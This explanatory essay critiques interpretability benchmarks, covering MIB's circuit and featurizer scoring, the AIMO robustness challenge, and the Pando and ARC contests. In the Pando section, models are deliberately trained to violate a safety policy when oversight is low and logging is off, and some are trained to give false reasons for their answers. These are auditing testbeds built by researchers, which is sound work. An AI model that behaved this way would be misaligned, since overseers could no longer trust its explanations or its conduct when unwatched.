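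Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could interpret roughly half as claiming more than the evidence supported. That figure depends on how they classified verbs. For example, they treated "encodes" as possibly implying a counterfactual claim, but many researchers may use it to mean only that a probe can find the information. The language in these papers is often ambiguous, but the findings it describes may still be correct.

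### A result that would validate a score

Organisers could test directly whether true explanations score higher than false ones. They would need networks with known mechanisms at several levels of realism. They could compile the first group with Tracr and train the second as in InterpBench. For the third, they could train pretrained language models further until each contained one new mechanism of their choosing, leaving backup components in place.

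For each network, they would write down the true explanation and 20 false ones. The false ones should include random circuits, parasites, and versions of the true explanation with one step wrong. Any circuit that responded like the true one to every intervention would also count as true, so that harmless differences wouldn't count as errors. The benchmark would then score all the explanations by its usual rule, without access to the planted answer.

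If the scores were unrelated to the truth, a true explanation would rank first in about 5% of networks. Explained variance, the share of the data's variation that an autoencoder reproduces, would probably do badly, because autoencoders with an explained variance of 71% recovered only 7–9% of the real features. A score would be convincing if it ranked a true explanation first in about 95% of networks at every level of realism, including the pretrained models. If that rate fell from 95% in the compiled networks to 60% in the pretrained ones, researchers would have good reason to distrust the score on a model whose mechanism nobody knows.

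## What happened on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark leaderboard

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a shared ranking can organise interpretability research. Mueller and colleagues released it in April 2025, and a workshop held a competition on it that summer. Some scores were near the maximum from the start. By late 2026, other researchers were regularly using MIB's data, and several had begun disputing how it scores circuits.

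### Tasks, models and tracks

MIB has one track for circuits and one for featurizers, and both use the same four tasks. Two have long been popular in interpretability research: completing the Mary-and-John sentence, and adding or subtracting numbers of up to two digits. Mueller and colleagues chose the other two, the multiple-choice question about an object's colour and ARC, because few people had studied them. ARC consists of school science questions and comes in an Easy and a Challenge version. The featurizer track also uses RAVEL's facts about cities.

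The models are GPT-2 small, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Google's Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Meta's Llama-3.1 (8 billion). MIB pairs a model with a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right, which leaves eleven pairs in the circuit track. That track also includes a small InterpBench network with a known circuit.

Each task has training data, validation data for tuning, a public test set and a private test set. Most of the private test sets that Arad and colleagues list have between 586 and 1,188 items, but the one for colour questions has only 50.

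### Scoring circuits

Entrants in the circuit track usually submit an importance score for every connection between a model's components, such as from one attention head to a later one. The scoring program then builds nine circuits that keep at most the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the connections, and uses the whole network as the tenth.

To test a circuit, the program replaces everything outside it with values from a counterfactual input, one that should lead the model to a different answer. It then calculates faithfulness, $f$, which is 1 when the circuit matches the model perfectly.

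MIB combines the results for all sizes in two ways. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the connections, then

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

One metric is the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), where higher is better, and the other is the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), where 0 is best. CPR suits finding the components that help with a task, while CMD suits explaining the model's behavior, including the components that hurt its performance.

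These aims conflict. A circuit that leaves out GPT-2 small's two heads against "Mary" can prefer "Mary" more strongly than the model does, so $f$ rises above 1. CPR goes up and CMD gets worse. In general,

$$\text{CMD} \ge |1 - \text{CPR}|$$

because the average size of a gap can't be smaller than the size of the average gap. A perfect CMD of 0 therefore requires a CPR of exactly 1. Yet methods can do very well on both rankings, because researchers may build different circuits for each. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), which applies MIB's scoring program to a new method, selects connections with high positive scores for CPR and connections with large scores of either sign for CMD.

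### Scoring concepts

The featurizer track tests whether a method can locate a variable from a simple algorithm inside the model. One example in Mueller and colleagues' paper is the carry digit in an addition such as 12 + 9. The ones digits add up to 11, so the algorithm writes 1 and carries 1, which makes the tens digit 2 and the answer 21.

Suppose a researcher thinks that part of the model's internal vector holds the carry. She runs the model on 12 + 5, which has no carry, and copies that part into the run on 12 + 9. With a carry of 0, the algorithm would give 11. If the model also answers 11, the swap counts as a success. If it answers 17, the copied part probably held the whole answer to 12 + 5, not only the carry. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of successes over many such swaps.

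The Mary-and-John task is an exception. MIB scores it by the squared distance between the model's logit and the logit the algorithm predicts, according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a study of such interventions.

### The first results

Attribution methods did best on circuits, along with a method that learns which connections to keep. Attribution patching is a cheap estimate of activation patching. Instead of running the model once for every component it replaces, it uses the slope of the output:

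$$\Delta m \approx (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is an internal value on the original input, $a'$ is its value on the counterfactual input, and $m$ is the logit difference. The estimate is poor when the slope changes between $a$ and $a'$. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the slope at several points between them, and Mueller and colleagues found that it generally improved the circuits.

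They also found that methods using counterfactual values did better than methods using averages. This is partly because MIB also uses counterfactual values to test the circuits. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for circuit research, warns that changing the replacement method can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

The InterpBench network's true circuit is known, so it can be used to check the scores. MIB measures how well a method ranks the true connections by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true connection ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives about 0.5. The CMD figures below are averages over the eleven task-model pairs, calculated from the results in Arad and colleagues.

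| Method | Average CMD | AUROC on the known circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Plain attribution, counterfactual values | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Plain attribution, average values | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Random ranking | 0.72 | 0.44 |

Both measures easily separate real methods from a random ranking, but the method with the best (lowest) average CMD has the worst (lowest) AUROC of the four. With only one network of this type, the mismatch could be an accident of that network. It is still a reason not to treat small differences in CMD as differences in how much of the true mechanism a method finds.

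Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the internal vector that puts the variable in a few dimensions, did best on concepts. DAS trains directly on swaps for that variable, so its lead over unsupervised methods is unsurprising. The comparison between sparse autoencoder features and raw dimensions is fairer, because MIB uses the same labelled procedure to choose which features or dimensions to swap. These are the results for Llama-3.1, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

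| Method | Answer letter | Position of answer | Carry | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94% (100%) | 77% (91%) | 54% (65%) | 75% (83%) |
| Selected raw dimensions | 86% (100%) | 66% (73%) | 47% (58%) | 68% (80%) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 80% (99%) | 58% (65%) | 38% (55%) | 64% (72%) |
| Whole vector | 77% (100%) | 46% (68%) | 35% (45%) | 53% (62%) |

Arad and colleagues' results allow twelve comparisons between autoencoder features and raw dimensions on Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. The raw dimensions have the higher average in all twelve, but at the best layer the autoencoder features are ahead in three, each by one point. Mueller and colleagues mention one exception in favour of autoencoders, the continent variable in Gemma-2, and add that autoencoder performance varies widely, from close to the best method to close to the worst.

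Scores for the best layer can be misleading. At one layer of Llama-3.1, swapping the entire vector changes the answer letter every time, even though this uses no featurizer. The model has probably settled on a letter by that layer, so swapping the whole vector swaps the letter too. The average over layers is more informative about the method.

### Scores near the ceiling

When MIB was released, integrated gradients over inputs already had CMD scores between 0.00 and 0.04, where 0 is best, on the Mary-and-John and arithmetic tasks. Models took fifteen months to get that close to GLUE's ceiling, although MIB's designers were testing methods that researchers had spent years developing. There was more room for improvement on ARC-Challenge, where the best score among the same group of methods was 0.18.

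Scores on the carry variable also left room for improvement, with the best layer reaching 65% on Llama-3.1 and 44% on Gemma-2. But nobody knows whether 100% is attainable. Yaniv Nikankin and several colleagues, including Mueller, have argued that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics instead of a general algorithm. If so, a model may have no carry variable to find, and the low scores would reflect how the model does arithmetic.

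The near-perfect CMD scores don't show that researchers could find small, accurate circuits either. Suppose a method's circuits recover little of the behaviour at the smallest sizes but match the model once they include at least 10% of its connections. The last column gives the area between the faithfulness curve and 1 from the previous size to the current one, assuming that the curve is straight between sizes and that its distance from 1 is 1 below 0.1%.

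| Share of connections | $f$ | Added to CMD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.0010 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.0010 |
| 0.5% | 0.3 | 0.0024 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.0030 |
| 2% | 0.7 | 0.0040 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.0060 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 20%, 50% and 100% | 1 | 0 |

The total is about 0.02, which would be among the leading scores on the Mary-and-John task, even though the circuit with 1% of the connections recovers only half of the behaviour.

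Large circuits dominate the score because the integral weights each range of circuit sizes by its width. Circuits with up to 1% of the connections cover only a hundredth of the scale, so a method whose circuits recovered nothing at those sizes would lose only 0.01. Circuits with more than half of the connections cover half of the scale, although circuits that large explain very little.

This can put methods in the wrong order. A second method's circuits could match the model exactly at every size except 20% and 50%, where they overshoot by 5%. Its CMD would be 0.03, so it would rank below the first method, even though its smallest circuit is perfect and the first method's smallest circuit does nothing. If the organisers instead averaged the gap over the logarithm of the size, from 0.1% to 100%, the first method would score 0.33 and the second 0.01.

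MIB's circuit track was therefore nearly saturated on some tasks by its own measure, though the underlying problem was unsolved. A new scale would restore some headroom without new tasks. The organisers already have the values of $f$ at each size, so they could publish them next to the total.

### The 2025 shared task

The first competition on MIB was the shared task at the 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop. The call for entries, BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), appeared on 14 May, with a deadline of 1 August. Entrants could submit twice a week and didn't have to cover every task and model.

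Four teams entered ten methods, while the first ImageNet challenge drew eleven teams. There were fewer than four independent groups, because two of the teams had eight authors in common. Two of the organisers, Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, also co-wrote another team's entry. Nothing suggests that the two organisers misused the private test, but the common task framework relies on a neutral party to keep score, and one was hard to find in a field this small.

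Three teams worked on circuits. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), kept the existing importance scores but changed how they used them to choose connections. Because a connection can seem to help on some examples and hurt on others, they recalculated the scores on resampled training data and dropped connections whose scores had an unstable sign. They also tried reserving a fixed part of the circuit for connections that help, and using an optimisation method to choose the whole circuit at once instead of adding one connection at a time. They used the validation data to pick the best combination for each measure, and chose different combinations for CMD and CPR.

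Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined several methods. Their best version averaged the scores from three kinds of attribution patching and a slower method that learns which connections to prune. The third circuit team, Nicolò Brunello and colleagues, scored complete paths from the input to the output. On the Mary-and-John task, their method had a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 small but 0.57 for Qwen-2.5, not much better than the 0.72 of a random ranking.

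This table compares the best entry with the best of the existing methods that Arad and colleagues list.

| Task and model | CMD, existing | CMD, entries | CPR, existing | CPR, entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.30 | 2.43 |
| Mary-and-John, Qwen-2.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.63 | 1.88 |
| Mary-and-John, Gemma-2 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 3.20 | 3.01 |
| Mary-and-John, Llama-3.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.08 | 2.39 |
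| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| Colours, Qwen-2.5 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.16 | 1.19 |
| Colours, Gemma-2 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 1.71 | 1.70 |
| Colours, Llama-3.1 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 1.87 | 1.22 |
| ARC Easy, Gemma-2 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.70 | 1.63 |
| ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 | 0.11 | no entry | 1.04 | no entry |
| ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 | 0.18 | no entry | 0.98 | no entry |

On CMD, the best entry beat the existing methods on only three of nine pairs, each time by 0.01, and was worse on four. The gains in CPR were clearer, with improvements on five of the nine. Arad and colleagues describe the gains as notable, but even these small differences are hard to interpret. They say that all the scores come from the private test, yet the figures for existing methods match the MIB paper's public test results. If the entries were tested on unfamiliar names and the older methods weren't, the table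 may understate the progress.

Nobody entered ARC Challenge, the task with the most room for improvement. MIB runs that task only on Llama-3.1, its largest model, and Arad and colleagues suggest that limited memory or computing time may explain some of the gaps in submissions. The teams may have worked on the nearly saturated tasks simply because those needed the fewest computing resources.

The fourth team, led by Lea Hirlimann, worked on concepts and extended DAS with non-linear functions. On Llama-3.1, average accuracy rose from 58% to 70% for a city's country and from 75% to 84% for its continent. These were the largest improvements in the competition, but the organisers warned that they might not be real. They cited Sutter and colleagues' work on flexible maps and asked for further checks that the model contains the variable.

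The results are slightly reassuring. A simpler version with much less capacity did about as well as the full one, and it had no advantage over DAS on the carry variable (53% against 54%). A featurizer that could construct any variable should have succeeded on the carry variable too. Running the same featurizer on an untrained model with random weights would be a better check. If it still reached 70% on countries, the gain would not be credible.

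### The leaderboard in 2026

A much larger jump came the following year. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), by Arora and colleagues, introduces MAttr, a method that learns its importance scores by training, and reports that it ranks first on the official circuit leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up.

The intact model would score 1. MAttr's average of 5.6 means that its circuits, averaged over sizes and tasks, recover more than five times the preference for the right answer that they are meant to explain. By the inequality above, their average CMD is at least 4.6. MAttr may be excellent at finding components that push towards the right answer, which is a legitimate use of CPR. But anyone who took its first place to mean that it best explains how the models work would be badly misled.

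Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, make the same complaint about CPR. They sum $1 - \text{CMD}$ over twelve combinations of task and model, so a perfect method would score 12. Their own method scores 9.1 and MAttr's released circuits score 1.0. That 1.0 can't come from the same circuits and calculation as the CPR of 5.6, because the sum would then be far below zero. They may have selected MAttr's components differently for CMD or counted negative values as zero. Integrated gradients over inputs had already scored higher than 9.1 in 2025, when its eleven scores added up to 10.2 out of 11, though that method ranks individual connections, which usually gives better circuits than ranking whole components.

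Vaidyanathan and colleagues are mainly concerned that components can hide one another's effects. In the Mary-and-John circuit, replacing the main name-copying heads reduces the logit difference by only 0.14, because backup heads take over. Replacing the backup heads reduces it by 0.74, so a method that scores each group alone ranks the backups higher. When the researchers hold later components at their original values during the replacement, the main heads score 1.16 and the backups 0.60, which is the order one would expect.

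They also propose other ways to score a circuit. One measures how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit is removed, and another subtracts the damage that removal does to other tasks. Their summary score gives small circuits more weight with a logarithmic scale. On a subject-verb agreement task, they show two curves for Qwen3, a newer Alibaba model. One rises early, and the other rises late and overshoots. Both of MIB's measures rank the late curve as better. The criticism of MIB is sound, but a team that introduces both a method and the measures on which it wins is no longer working within the common task framework.

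Other researchers have proposed smaller fixes. *Query Circuits* (2025) caps the penalty at each circuit size, reverses the scale so that higher is better, and reports each size separately. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses circuits from InterpBench and published analyses to test whether a score can identify the worse of two equal-sized circuits. This tests the score independently of the search method, which MIB's leaderboard cannot do.

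### Who uses MIB, and whether it steers them

Several papers since the shared task have used MIB for its data and scoring code. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses MIB's prompts for the Mary-and-John and multiple-choice tasks, and finds that a new way of tracing circuits scores about as well as attribution patching. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compares its own CMD scores on Llama-3.1 with figures from the original MIB paper, which avoided rerunning every older method. *When Attribution Patching Lies* finds that attribution patching understates one head's effect on the Mary-and-John task by a factor of 4.4, and corrects for the changing slope. On MIB's public test, the corrected method improves both CPR and CMD over the earlier attribution methods in five of six settings.

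Some researchers benefited from having the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) as a shared benchmark, but they ran the tests themselves. *From Directions to Regions* (2026), which proposes an alternative to sparse autoencoders, reports its scores on the validation data, which MIB provides for tuning. It claims in one place to outperform supervised methods and in another to be "often" competitive with them. Independent scoring on a private test set would have given readers a single answer.

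Practice on the featurizer track has improved in some ways. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) compares its method with DAS using the same number of dimensions at each point in the model, and includes randomly chosen dimensions as a baseline. But like MIB, it mostly reports single training runs. When its researchers repeated one experiment three times, the scores varied by about 0.9 points either way, so a one-point lead on this track is weak evidence that a method is better. *Whose Effect Is It?* argues that the way researchers train such methods can inflate the reported effects.

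MIB probably influenced how people already working on circuits tune and compare their methods. Nikankin and colleagues' separate recipes for CPR and CMD are direct evidence of this, since nobody would need two recipes without two rankings. There is much less evidence that MIB changed which problems people work on or drew in newcomers, and the first shared task attracted very few.

The sparse autoencoder result would be a good test of whether MIB has a deeper influence. If MIB steers the field, researchers who need to locate a known concept should have moved from autoencoders to supervised methods such as DAS after April 2025, and should give MIB as a reason. Counting the methods used in papers before and after that date would show whether they moved, but other disappointments with autoencoders could explain the change, so the researchers would also need to be asked why. For circuits, one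 could look at people who study a new behaviour and have no method of their own to promote. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) comes close to such a case. It studies how a number mentioned earlier in a prompt pulls a model's answer towards it, and follows MIB's way of classifying attribution methods. It also checks that its measure tracks the behaviour before looking for a circuit, which a high place on the leaderboard doesn't require.

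The clearest sign of MIB's authority would be reviewers expecting a private MIB score for every new circuit method, as vision reviewers came to expect ImageNet scores. In July 2026, fifteen months after MIB's release, *CircuitKIT* still reported that each research group's code uses its own replacement method and that scores can't be compared across papers.

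## Scoring interpretability by what it predicts

The disputes over *MIB*'s circuit scores arise because nobody can look up the correct circuit of an ordinary language model. Some researchers want to avoid this by scoring methods on questions about the model's behaviour, which a referee can answer by running the model. The method with the most correct answers ranks first, whether or not it explains how the model works.

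### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

On 28 July, NeurIPS 2026, a major machine learning conference, announced that it had accepted the AIMO Interpretability Challenge as one of its 16 competitions. The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) is a separate contest in which AI systems solve new olympiad problems. Entrants in the interpretability challenge receive a problem, a language model that solves it, and a type of alteration, such as rewording. They have to predict whether the model will still solve altered versions of the problem.

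Štefánik and colleagues, who organise the challenge, generate the altered versions from templates. One template leaves blanks for the side lengths in a triangle problem and includes a short program that calculates the answer for any lengths. Other alterations rename the variables, change the setting, or add typing errors or irrelevant facts. Some remove a premise, so the right response is that the problem has no solution.

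The organisers then run the model on the altered versions. If it fails on a share $q$ of them, the label is

$$y = \begin{cases} 0 \ (\text{not robust}) & \text{if } q > \tfrac{1}{2} \\ 1 \ (\text{robust}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A model that fails on 40% of the versions therefore counts as robust, although Štefánik and colleagues also describe the task as predicting success on all of them. They plan to leave out unclear cases, where the model doesn't reliably solve the original or the alteration doesn't consistently worsen its performance. This makes the labels more reliable, but a real auditor has to judge the unclear cases too.

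The labels can also be wrong if a template is flawed. The program for the triangle problem expresses a length as a fraction, but it tries only denominators below 1,000. Sides of 101, 120 and 41 meet the template's conditions, and the exact fraction has a denominator of 1,020,341. The program would return a wrong answer, and a model's correct answer would be marked wrong. The organisers can avoid this by choosing lengths that give simple fractions, but someone has to check that they do.

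Their examples of fragile models need the same caution. Rewording one problem cut GPT-5.2's success rate from 100% to 60%, and adding typing errors to another cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. All the published rates are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten attempts per rate. With so few attempts, Gemini's fall from six successes to three could easily be chance.

The plan provides 150 problems for training and 30 private ones for testing, and about half of each set had never appeared on the internet. With at least eight models, that gives roughly 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases if every model solves every problem, since a case counts only if the model solves the original. The organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026, and no results seem to be public yet.

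### Confidence as a competitor

The organisers have published two baselines for a single model with 8 billion parameters. A probe that reads the model's internal values at the end of the problem predicted robustness with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that uses the model's confidence as the model writes out its reasoning reached 69%.

Confidence's lead is uncertain. Štefánik and colleagues report the two results as 58.4% ± 7.5 and 69.2% ± 10.1, from ten rounds in which they trained on most of a sample and tested on the rest. The lead is probably real if the ranges are standard deviations across rounds, but an 11-point gap could be chance if they are margins of error for the averages. Both results are also the best of several classifiers, which inflates them slightly.

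Still, a confidence signal could plausibly win the contest without explaining anything. A model that is less confident about a problem is more likely to fail when someone rewords it, and a classifier can learn this without identifying the step that will go wrong. The inference programs in GLUE similarly benefited from clues in the workers' wording. But those clues came from how people had written the dataset, while low confidence comes from the model itself and may well predict its failures on new problems too. The classifier would be a sound predictor, but it wouldn't show which AI "truly understands the problem", which is what Štefánik and colleagues invited entrants to tell on the organisers' website.

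An entrant might do better with an even simpler strategy, by rewording each problem several times, running the model on each version, and checking whether the answers agree. The entrant could do this in the hour each entry gets per problem on a machine with eight graphics processors. The rules forbid extra labelled examples of the alterations in the test, but this strategy needs no labels, and the rules allow statistics that come only from a model's outputs.

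Defenders of the contest can reply that interpretability should have to beat such competitors. A company that wants to know whether a model will break has no reason to study its internals if asking it the same question five times gives a better prediction. Štefánik and colleagues expect that a model's behaviour on the original problem usually won't be enough to predict whether it will break. They call this an assumption, and add that a result against it would matter to anyone deploying these models.

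The reply is a good one, but it implies that the challenge should score methods differently, by how much they add to easily obtained signals such as confidence. Suppose confidence alone predicts 69% of the labels, and confidence together with a probe predicts 75%. The internal values then contributed 6 percentage points, even if the probe alone would score only 58% and rank near the bottom.

*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) combines three signals on multiple-choice questions: the margin by which a model prefers its answer, how far a rewrite of the question moves the model's internal vector, and how much the following layers amplify that movement. Together they predict which rewrites will turn a right answer into a wrong one, including for unseen kinds of rewrite. However, measuring the movement requires running the model on the rewritten question, at which point one could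 check its answer directly.

Organisers could also make a test of 30 problems less coarse by scoring each problem with a graded measure instead of a pass-or-fail label. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study of physics questions, uses edits symbolically proven to leave the correct answer unchanged, and measures how far each edit shifts the model's confidence. A model can then count as sensitive even if it never gives a wrong answer.

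### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Interpretability has already lost one prominent comparison of this kind. In March 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported how well sparse autoencoders helped to detect harmful requests to a language model. Their competitor was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the values in an internal vector $h$ and converts it into a probability:

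$$p(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The autoencoder version used the same formula but replaced $h$ with the activity of a few autoencoder features. If an autoencoder separates a model's real concepts, a few of its features should be enough to detect harmful intent, even in unfamiliar requests.

The plain probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of requests not in its training data. The autoencoder probes did worse, especially on the unfamiliar requests, and training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority. Mueller and colleagues reached a similar result on *MIB*.

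The result is strong evidence against using these autoencoders as detectors when labelled examples are available, but weaker evidence about their value for understanding. To train a probe, someone must first name the concept and label examples of it, while an autoencoder might reveal a concept nobody had thought to look for. The DeepMind team found the features useful for noticing spurious patterns in a dataset. Noticing these patterns could save someone from training a probe on the wrong thing, but a score for detecting harmful requests doesn't measure that benefit.

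### Pando

Nobody knows how the olympiad models reach their answers, so the AIMO challenge can't show whether a successful predictor has found the real reason. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested predictions on models whose reasons for answering they had chosen.

Each model is a copy of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, trained to answer yes or no to cases with ten named fields. Its rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy. The rule might be to say yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70, and to ignore the other seven fields.

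Of the 720 models, a third learned to give their true reasons after each answer, a third learned to give confident false reasons that cite unrelated fields, and a third learned to give no reasons. These differences matter because an auditor can sometimes discover a model's rule just by asking. An interpretability tool may then seem to work when the auditor actually learned the rule from the model's own explanation.

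In the test, an AI agent is given a model's answers to ten random cases and has to predict the model's answers to 90 others. Some agents also receive the output of one interpretability tool on the same ten cases. GPT-5.1 writes a rule from this material, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to the other 90 cases. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| What the agent receives besides ten answers | Models with no reasons | Models with true reasons | Models with false reasons |
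|---|---|---|---|
| RelP, a refined gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Nothing, but a program searches all decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the model worked best when its answers were truthful, and made results slightly worse when they weren't. The gradient methods, which estimate how strongly each field affects the answer, added roughly 3 to 6 points in every column. Autoencoder features and circuit tracing did not reliably help. Most of these averages have a margin of error of about 2 points.

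The program in the last row uses no internal information and no language model. It finds the decision trees that fit the ten answers and takes a majority vote among them. On models with false reasons, it does as well as RelP. It has an unfair advantage, since it was built with the knowledge that the rule is a decision tree. But the ten answers evidently contained information that the ordinary agent missed, so part of RelP's gain may have come from helping the agent reason about the answers it already had.

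Zhong and colleagues offer a bound on how much a tool can help:

$$0 \le A(D,V,W) - A(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

Here $A$ is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the listed material, $D$ is the ten answers, $V$ is the stated reasons and $W$ is the tool's output. $I$ is the information the output adds about the model's answer $Y$ to a new case $X$. If the output adds no information, a perfect predictor can't gain from it. But GPT-5.1 isn't a perfect predictor, so even a real gain in the table doesn't prove that the output adds information.

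A second score, which checks whether the written rule names the right fields, gives better evidence for RelP. It combines the share of named fields that belong to the true rule with the share of the true rule's fields that the agent named. On models without reasons, the agent with RelP scored 78.4, against 61.6 for the agent with only the answers and 68.0 for the tree search. RelP therefore did reveal something about the models that the other two methods missed.

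On the hardest rules, which used four fields, RelP raised the field score from 34.0 to 56.7 but accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%. The agent got much better at identifying which fields mattered, but it still failed to work out the thresholds or how the fields combined. A leaderboard that ranked methods only by accuracy would have missed most of RelP's contribution.

Zhong and colleagues also looked at why the other tools failed. For 80 of the models, they used each tool's output to score each field and measured what explained the differences between scores. Whether a field belonged to the true rule explained an extra 56% of the variation with RelP and 19% with plain gradients, but no more than about 2% with the other tools. Scores from the logit lens, which translates internal vectors directly into words, mostly reflected which field was being scored.

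This may be somewhat unfair to autoencoders. Google DeepMind trained the ones in the test on Gemma 2 before Pando's rules were added, so they may have no features for the new computation. The scores also depended on whether a feature's written description mentioned the field, so the test could miss a useful feature if its description was poor.

### Scores that depend on a judge

Other researchers plant a quirk in a model and check whether a tool reveals it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) scores two tools this way. The first, Activation Oracle, describes the model's activations, and an AI judge rates how relevant the descriptions are to the quirk. The second, the logit lens, is scored by the probability it gives to words that the judge considers related to the quirk.

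These scores can't be compared, because one is a rating and the other a probability. The judge also knows the quirk. If a model secretly promotes a brand of coffee, the judge will recognise "roast" as relevant, but an auditor who doesn't know the quirk may overlook it. The paper also reports each tool's best score across several layers, and an auditor wouldn't know which layer to choose. Pando's agents have to make predictions without such help, so their scores are more informative about real audits.

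### Prediction without explanation

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, ran a contest in which a program could predict a network's average output without explaining the network at all. Entrants wrote programs that take in the weights of a random network and estimate its average output over random inputs. The obvious method is to run the network on many inputs and average the results. ARC wants methods that work from the weights instead, because a dangerous AI system might behave well on every input a tester thinks of.

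Entrants may use any method. The contest's host, AIcrowd, ranks entries by their squared error, with a discount for using less than the allowed amount of computation:

$$s = \text{MSE} \cdot \max\left(0.5, \frac{C}{B}\right)$$

Here $C$ is the computation used and $B$ is the budget. One entrant, skye_nygaard (2026), reported a first-phase score 4.2 times better than random sampling in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*. The entry runs every network on the same fixed inputs, which are spread so evenly that the average is exact for simple functions. The error was only about 2.7 times smaller, and the rest of the advantage seems to come from the discount.

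This is clever mathematics, but it treats all networks alike and doesn't show how any of them works. The organisers had planned for this problem by reserving $20,000 of the $100,000 in prizes for the entry that most advances ARC's research, judged on its ideas as well as its score. ARC still expects methods that avoid sampling to win in the end. Entries for the final phase closed on 17 October, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, and no final ranking seems to be public.

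### Prediction as a common target

Prediction tasks have much of what made shared tests useful in speech and vision. A referee can score every entry the same way, whether it uses circuits, probes or autoencoders, and outsiders can understand the result. The AIMO challenge uses the strong models that people want to audit, and offers teams up to 10,000 hours on advanced graphics processors. But its organisers expect only 20 to 40 good entries, while the latest AIMO contest had more than 4,000 teams.

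Such a ranking risks steering people towards better confidence signals. Pando guards against this by making the agent write down a rule, from which a second model makes the predictions. An agent therefore can't score well without a statement that someone could read and check. This may be why accuracy and the field score mostly agree, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 across the eight language-model agents tested on models without reasons. RelP and plain gradients lead on both scores, although many of the differences further down are too small to mean much.

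Pando has also been tried once as a target for optimization. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, spend about 25 hours improving an entry. After 78 experiments and $600 in fees, the entry's accuracy was only one or two points above RelP's. The agent discarded more than 45 ideas, including autoencoder features and attention weights, and found no new source of information. The small gains carried over to scenarios the agent had not practised on, so it had not merely tuned the entry to the test. A day of automated work is weak evidence of what a research community would find in five years, but it suggests that a leaderboard alone won't quickly produce a new kind of method.

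The AIMO organisers could adopt Pando's main safeguard. Each entrant would state in one sentence which feature of the problem the model's solution depends on, for example that the triangle has whole-number sides. Mathematicians who had not seen the robustness labels would then write two new versions of the problem, one changing that feature and one making a change of similar size elsewhere. As a control, they would do the same with features suggested by someone who had seen only the model's written solution and its confidence.

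Suppose the models fail on 60% of the versions aimed at features from the best entries, 35% of those aimed at the control's features, and 20% of the rest. The best entries would have found weaknesses that a reader of the outputs couldn't. If the entries that do well on this test also top the ordinary leaderboard, predicting robustness would be a reasonable common target. If the top entries can't beat the control, the leaderboard is rewarding prediction alone, though its winners may still be useful to a company choosing a model. Thirty problems would barely be enough to detect a gap of 25 points, but the test could also use the 150 training problems, since the new versions would not have appeared in anyone's training data.
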